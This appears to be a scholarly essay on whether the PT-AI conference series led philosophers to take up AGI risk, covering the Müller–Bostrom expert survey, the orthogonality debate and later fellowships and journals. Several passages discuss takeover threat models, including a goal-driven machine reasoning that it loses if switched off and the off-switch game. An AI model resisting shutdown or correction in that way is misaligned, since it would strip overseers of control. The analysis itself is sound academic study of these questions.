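Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what figures experts would give. The AI researcher Donald Michie had already polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does. They coined the term so that respondents wouldn't associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They sent it to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

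- **PT-AI:** people who had taken part in the Thessaloniki conference more than a year earlier
- **AGI:** people who had attended AGI-12 or AGI-Impacts about ten days earlier
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers
- **TOP100:** the hundred most cited living authors in AI

They asked respondents when they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. Respondents answered the other main questions on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point. They estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. They also divided 100% among five possible long-term effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

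| Group | Replies | 10% / 50% / 90% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 / 30 years of HLMI | "Bad" plus "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 10% / 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 15% / 90% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 5% / 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 5% / 50% | 21% |
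| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 10% / 75% | 31% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the figures for harm are averages. The abstract rounds the 31% to "about one in three".

That figure depends heavily on who replied. The PT-AI and AGI groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies (68%) and put the probability of bad outcomes at slightly more than a third, while the 55 replies from the two technical groups averaged 20%. The overall figure would fall to 28% if each group had equal weight, and to 25% if the groups were weighted by the number of people invited. The gap is wider for existential catastrophe alone, which the PT-AI and AGI groups put at 18% and 24%, and the technical groups at 6% and 8%.

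The AGI group had a similar effect on the other results. Its median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The overall 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years is higher than the median of every group except AGI. The dates also exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for a 90% chance of HLMI. Counting them would make the 90% date later than 2075.

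None of this shows that the technical groups were right. People who had listened to arguments about AGI risk may have understood it better, or they may have gone to the conferences because they were already worried. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show that PT-AI changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked the participants the same questions before they went to Thessaloniki. The survey is a poor guide to what philosophers thought because only 20 of the 170 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, so at least 23 of the 43 PT-AI replies came from people in other fields.

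Müller and Bostrom worried about a different bias, that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would not reply. Dreyfus, one of these sceptics, told them that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire", that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and that even writing the questions was a waste of time. His charge of bias had some basis, since the PT-AI and AGI groups knew the two organisers from their conferences, and the invitation said that the results would be used in Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*. But the invitation also urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, and sceptics who refused skewed the results away from scepticism.

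To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by email. Three answered. The one from PT-AI expected HLMI later than the group's median but earlier than its mean, and the two from TOP100 expected it earlier than both. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry but admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. Since 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, the result isn't reassuring. The comparison also covered only the dates, so it can't show whether people who expected less harm were less likely to reply.

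Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They still concluded that the results were "reason enough" to study superintelligence before it was too late. They then argued more modestly that they knew of no compelling reason to expect that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. This argument is better because it doesn't depend on the survey.

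Later surveys have reached many more AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the forecasts of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents also gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects of wording and the over-representation of optimists among the persistent weaknesses of expert surveys.

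## Did philosophers take up AGI risk afterwards, and was PT-AI the reason?

Philosophers did take up AGI risk, but most did so about ten years after the Thessaloniki meeting. Before that, a small number of people carried on the discussion, much of it about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

### The dispute over orthogonality

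Criticism of the thesis began before the special issue containing Bostrom's paper came out. The philosophy blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* published *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* on 3 April 2012. The blogger hadn't thought much about the singularity, but had worked on practical rationality for a PhD and wanted to know what Bostrom meant by "intelligence".

The blogger called Bostrom's answer to Parfit's Tuesday example "a dubious definitional game", because anyone really good at planning might be unable to stay indifferent to their own future pain. The blogger also complained that Bostrom answered objections to the thesis without giving an argument for it.

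Stuart Armstrong of FHI supplied one in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), and cited the blog post as an example of the criticism he was answering. He defended a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, as long as the goal isn't impossibly complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argued that anyone who denies this must say there is some goal that no agent could pursue effectively. A society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. The society couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself either, which Armstrong thought contradicted everything known about human nature.

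Armstrong also pointed out that people's goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If engineers could copy a human brain into software, they could build an AI with any of these goals. He admitted that his arguments didn't prove the thesis for machines people could build, but only made it more likely. He thought its main use for designers was as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

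Müller himself later challenged the way others used the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it (the "singularity claim").
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

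They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning throughout, in this case general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with far greater general intelligence couldn't do the same, so the second premise is doubtful.

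Suppose instead that it is instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has plenty of this but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that electricity, money and its opponents' weaknesses also affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view as the general does should also be able to ask whether winning at Go matters. The argument for existential risk requires a machine that can see it will lose if someone turns it off but can't see that some things are more important than Go, a distinction they find arbitrary.

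They consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is really better than another, so the machine has nothing to discover. But then calling human extinction a "risk" only expresses a preference. The second is to say that the machine might know its goal was wrong without being motivated to change it. They reply that this claim needs its own defence, and that the argument would then no longer need orthogonality.

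A defender of Bostrom can answer that the line isn't arbitrary. Losing power affects whether the machine wins, so a machine that cares only about winning has a reason to think about it. Its opponents' suffering gives it no such reason unless the suffering affects the game. The machine could fully understand that people regard some things as more important than Go without agreeing. Reflecting on its goal need not change the goal either, because the machine has to judge it by some standard. If that standard is how many games it will win, it will approve of its present goal.

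On this reply, both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at planning across a wide range of situations. Müller and Cannon show that people change their goals, and a machine built like a person might too. But to dismiss the risk, they would have to show that nearly every superintelligence would change its goals in a way that was safe for people. They don't go that far, and they conclude that existential risk from AI is worth investigating.

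The dispute is also some evidence of PT-AI's influence. Müller and Cannon cite Bostrom's paper, the expert survey and Yampolskiy's paper on the "singularity paradox", all of which first appeared in PT-AI publications or at its meetings. But Müller had edited the publications containing all three, so these citations don't show that the work reached anyone new. Leonard Dung, who published a defence of orthogonality in 2024, was also close to the series, having helped Müller organise the 2023 conference, according to the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence.

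### From the encyclopedia to the journals

Müller also wrote "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work for philosophers. The first version, which the University of Leeds dates to April 2020, covers "Singularity" as the last of its main debates. Müller wrote there that the assumptions behind superintelligence had "not been investigated in detail", and he asked whether the concern was about a fictional AI based on human fears. He still thought the subject deserved discussion, since people who found a singularity unlikely might be wrong.

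Müller's 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article has a section called "Superintelligence & Existential Risk". He cites papers for and against orthogonality and writes that the discussion "has moved to the mainstream". He adds that mainstream philosophy journals that used to ignore AI now publish on it, and that more work on AI ethics has probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before. But he remains unconvinced about existential risk. He describes the two sides as entrenched and sees some of the discussion returning to more general risks from AI.

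Journal articles support his account. William D'Alessandro (2024) examines whether giving AI systems moral rules, such as duties not to harm people, would make them safe. His paper, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, one of the main journals of analytic philosophy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the areas of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most, including ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves and "corrigibility", roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it.

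Both men had been fellows of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that paid philosophers to work on the subject in 2023. According to Rutgers, his university, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini became interested in emerging technologies in graduate school and worked on AI safety during the fellowship. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* (2023) reports that the fellows produced eighteen papers and a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. One of the papers, J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Convergence?", is named after the second thesis in Bostrom's 2012 paper. Müller was one of the programme's thirteen guest speakers.

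The fellowship explains the timing of these papers much better than PT-AI does, because it gave philosophers money, colleagues and a journal issue to write for just as AI was improving quickly. PT-AI may have helped indirectly, through Bostrom's paper or Müller's talk, but readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) would have found both theses there too. For examples of theoretical work on aligning advanced AI with human interests, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites that book, Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and a paper by Ngo and colleagues, but no PT-AI publication.

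The new journal *Philosophy of AI* has a closer connection to the series because it publishes papers from the 2025 conference. Guido Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* introduces the opening paper, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, about how humanity might survive AI. They argue that people who dismiss the danger rely on "survival stories" that are as speculative as the stories of destruction. One survival story is that people will reliably detect dangerous systems and shut them down. But Goldstein had held the 2023 fellowship, so PT-AI's successors gave him a place to publish on a subject he was already working on.

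### What later meetings offered

PT-AI itself paid little more attention to AGI risk after 2013. In Leeds in 2017, three of the 28 section talks were clearly about making advanced AI safe, according to PT-AI's programme. Michael Prinzing spoke on "Friendly Superintelligence: All You Need is Love", and Tom Everitt on "A Vision for Safe AI". The third talk, by Everitt and four colleagues, analysed the off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether a machine would let a person turn it off. José Hernández-Orallo gave a keynote on human-level machine intelligence, but called it "mythical" in his title.

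PT-AI's *Conference Programme* (2021) lists 25 section talks in Gothenburg, three of them on AGI risk. Olle Häggström spoke on AGI, Cannon on aligning AI with human values, and Yampolskiy on scepticism about AI risk. None of the four keynotes was about AGI risk.

Interest then fell at the conference while it was growing elsewhere, so the conference wasn't leading the subject's growth. At the Erlangen meeting in December 2023, no talk had superintelligence or existential risk in its title. In the one poster that did, Kanyu Wang argued that this was "not the right time to prioritise AI existential risk", according to PT-AI. At the Amsterdam meeting, Markus Kneer gave a keynote on AI alignment, but no title in the programme of PhAI (2025) mentioned superintelligence or existential risk. Philosophers writing on these topics may have had better places to present their work by then.

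Müller now seems to regard AGI risk mainly as part of ethics. His 2025 overview of the philosophy of AI leaves ethics out, and in it he lists the main topics of artificial cognition as perception, action, meaning, rational choice, free will, consciousness and normativity. Philosophers could have added AGI risk to their field without much changing their view of what the older questions were.

### Attending didn't mean agreeing

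Daniel Dennett gave a keynote in Oxford in 2013. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, his answer to a question about thinking machines for the website Edge, Dennett (2015) compared the singularity to the tale that people die if they sneeze, belch and fart at the same time. He thought the alarm distracted people from the nearer danger of handing control to machines that don't understand what they are doing. Doctors, for example, would come to rely on diagnostic programs, and any doctor who overruled one would risk a malpractice suit. Each step would make sense on its own, but people might lose the skills they would need if the machines failed.

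Dennett's danger is real, but it doesn't rule out Bostrom's. A machine could harm people because they trusted it too much, or because it was very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

Mark Bishop, who spoke at Leeds in 2017, had also argued against the singularity in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a reply to a warning that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave on television in December 2014. He argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. He concludes that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, so machines will never make people redundant. He borrows Dreyfus's "first step fallacy" and says that a monkey climbing a tree gets a little nearer the moon but will never reach it.

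Only Bishop's third claim is directly about what computers can do, and AI's later progress in mathematics counts against it. The first two could be true even of a machine that outperformed people at everything. Bishop also asks why a robot without goals of its own would try to subjugate humanity unless someone had programmed it to. Omohundro had already offered an answer with his example of a chess computer, which could do harm without anyone programming it to.

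Bishop was worried about autonomous weapons. He describes two pricing programs on Amazon that kept raising their prices in response to each other until a book about flies cost more than $23 million. He warns that armed systems could escalate a border incident in the same way before anyone had time to stop them.

Luciano Floridi is another past invited speaker, according to *PT-AI 2021* (2021), a page about the conference from the Swedish research programme WASP. The 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article cites a 2016 piece by Floridi as an attempt to stop discussion of the "myth" of the singularity. It also reports that he counts current AI systems as agents but denies that they are intelligent.

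Stuart Russell became a prominent advocate of work on controlling AI, but he was interested in its consequences before he spoke at PT-AI. On 9 August 2013, six weeks before the Oxford meeting, he joined a panel called "AI: what if we succeed?" at a large AI conference in Beijing, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. His chapter in the Oxford volume was about rationality and intelligence, so he didn't use PT-AI to publish his concerns.

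### Was PT-AI the reason?

Other explanations for philosophers' interest are Chalmers, Bostrom's book, public warnings and progress in AI. Chalmers had the earliest effect, since he published his article on the singularity before PT-AI existed. When Dennett listed the "illustrious converts" who made the idea hard to dismiss, he named Chalmers, Hawking and Elon Musk, but not Bostrom, who had been publishing on superintelligence for much longer.

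Bostrom's 2014 book reached people who didn't need to read conference papers. In 2017 the AI researcher Yorick Wilks gave a seminar in Oxford criticising superintelligence, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Will There Be Superintelligence And Would It Hate Us?* (2017) describes the seminar as based partly on the book. The book reused the theses from the 2012 paper, so PT-AI may deserve some credit for publishing them first. But Bostrom already had an early manuscript in January 2011, and the blogger who criticised the paper in April 2012 could read it before the special issue came out.

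The public warnings came soon after the book. Hawking spoke in December 2014, and in January 2015 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss AI's opportunities and dangers and circulated an open letter. When the Oxford papers appeared, Müller (2016) wrote in *New Developments in the Philosophy of AI* that the long-term risks "now appear to be a worthy concern". This was stronger than his position in 2014, when he feared that work on the topic would look like theology, but much had happened outside PT-AI in between.

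Progress in AI best explains why so many philosophers took up AGI risk after 2020. The Center for AI Safety cited "dramatically" improving capabilities as a reason for its fellowship. PT-AI was probably not the main cause, because most of the growth did not come soon after its 2011 and 2013 meetings, and the conference did not go on leading it.

Download figures can't settle whether PT-AI led philosophers to take up AGI risk. PT-AI reports that people had downloaded the papers from the first two meetings about 115,000 times by 2017, and that they downloaded the 2017 volume 66,000 times in three years. By 2023 the total had passed 350,000, according to the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence. These numbers are large for academic philosophy, but most of the papers are about other subjects, and a download doesn't show that anyone read a paper or changed their mind. The 2017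 volume was also free for a time through a link on the conference's site. Citations are better evidence because they show that a writer found a work worth mentioning, but a philosopher who cites Bostrom's 2012 paper may have found it through his book.

The best argument that PT-AI mattered is that it helped give the later debate its terms. Müller put "The Superintelligent Will" in a respected philosophy journal when few philosophers took the subject seriously, and people still argue about both of its theses. The 2026 *Stanford Encyclopedia* article quotes the orthogonality thesis from the 2012 paper. Müller then kept raising the subject with philosophers for over a decade, through the survey, his own criticism of the argument, two versions of the encyclopedia article and his talk to the 2023 fellows. He might have done much less of this if he hadn't started the conference and met Bostrom's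 colleagues through it.

Nearly all of this could have happened without PT-AI, which is the best argument that it mattered little. Bostrom was an established author with a book under way and could have published the paper in another journal. Müller joined FHI's team because of the Oxford programme on future technology, which would have existed anyway. Dennett and Bishop were unpersuaded, Russell was already interested, and the philosophers who took up AI safety in 2023 had a fellowship to support them. PT-AI probably made the arguments easier for philosophers to find and cite, but it was not the main reason so many of them took up AGI risk.
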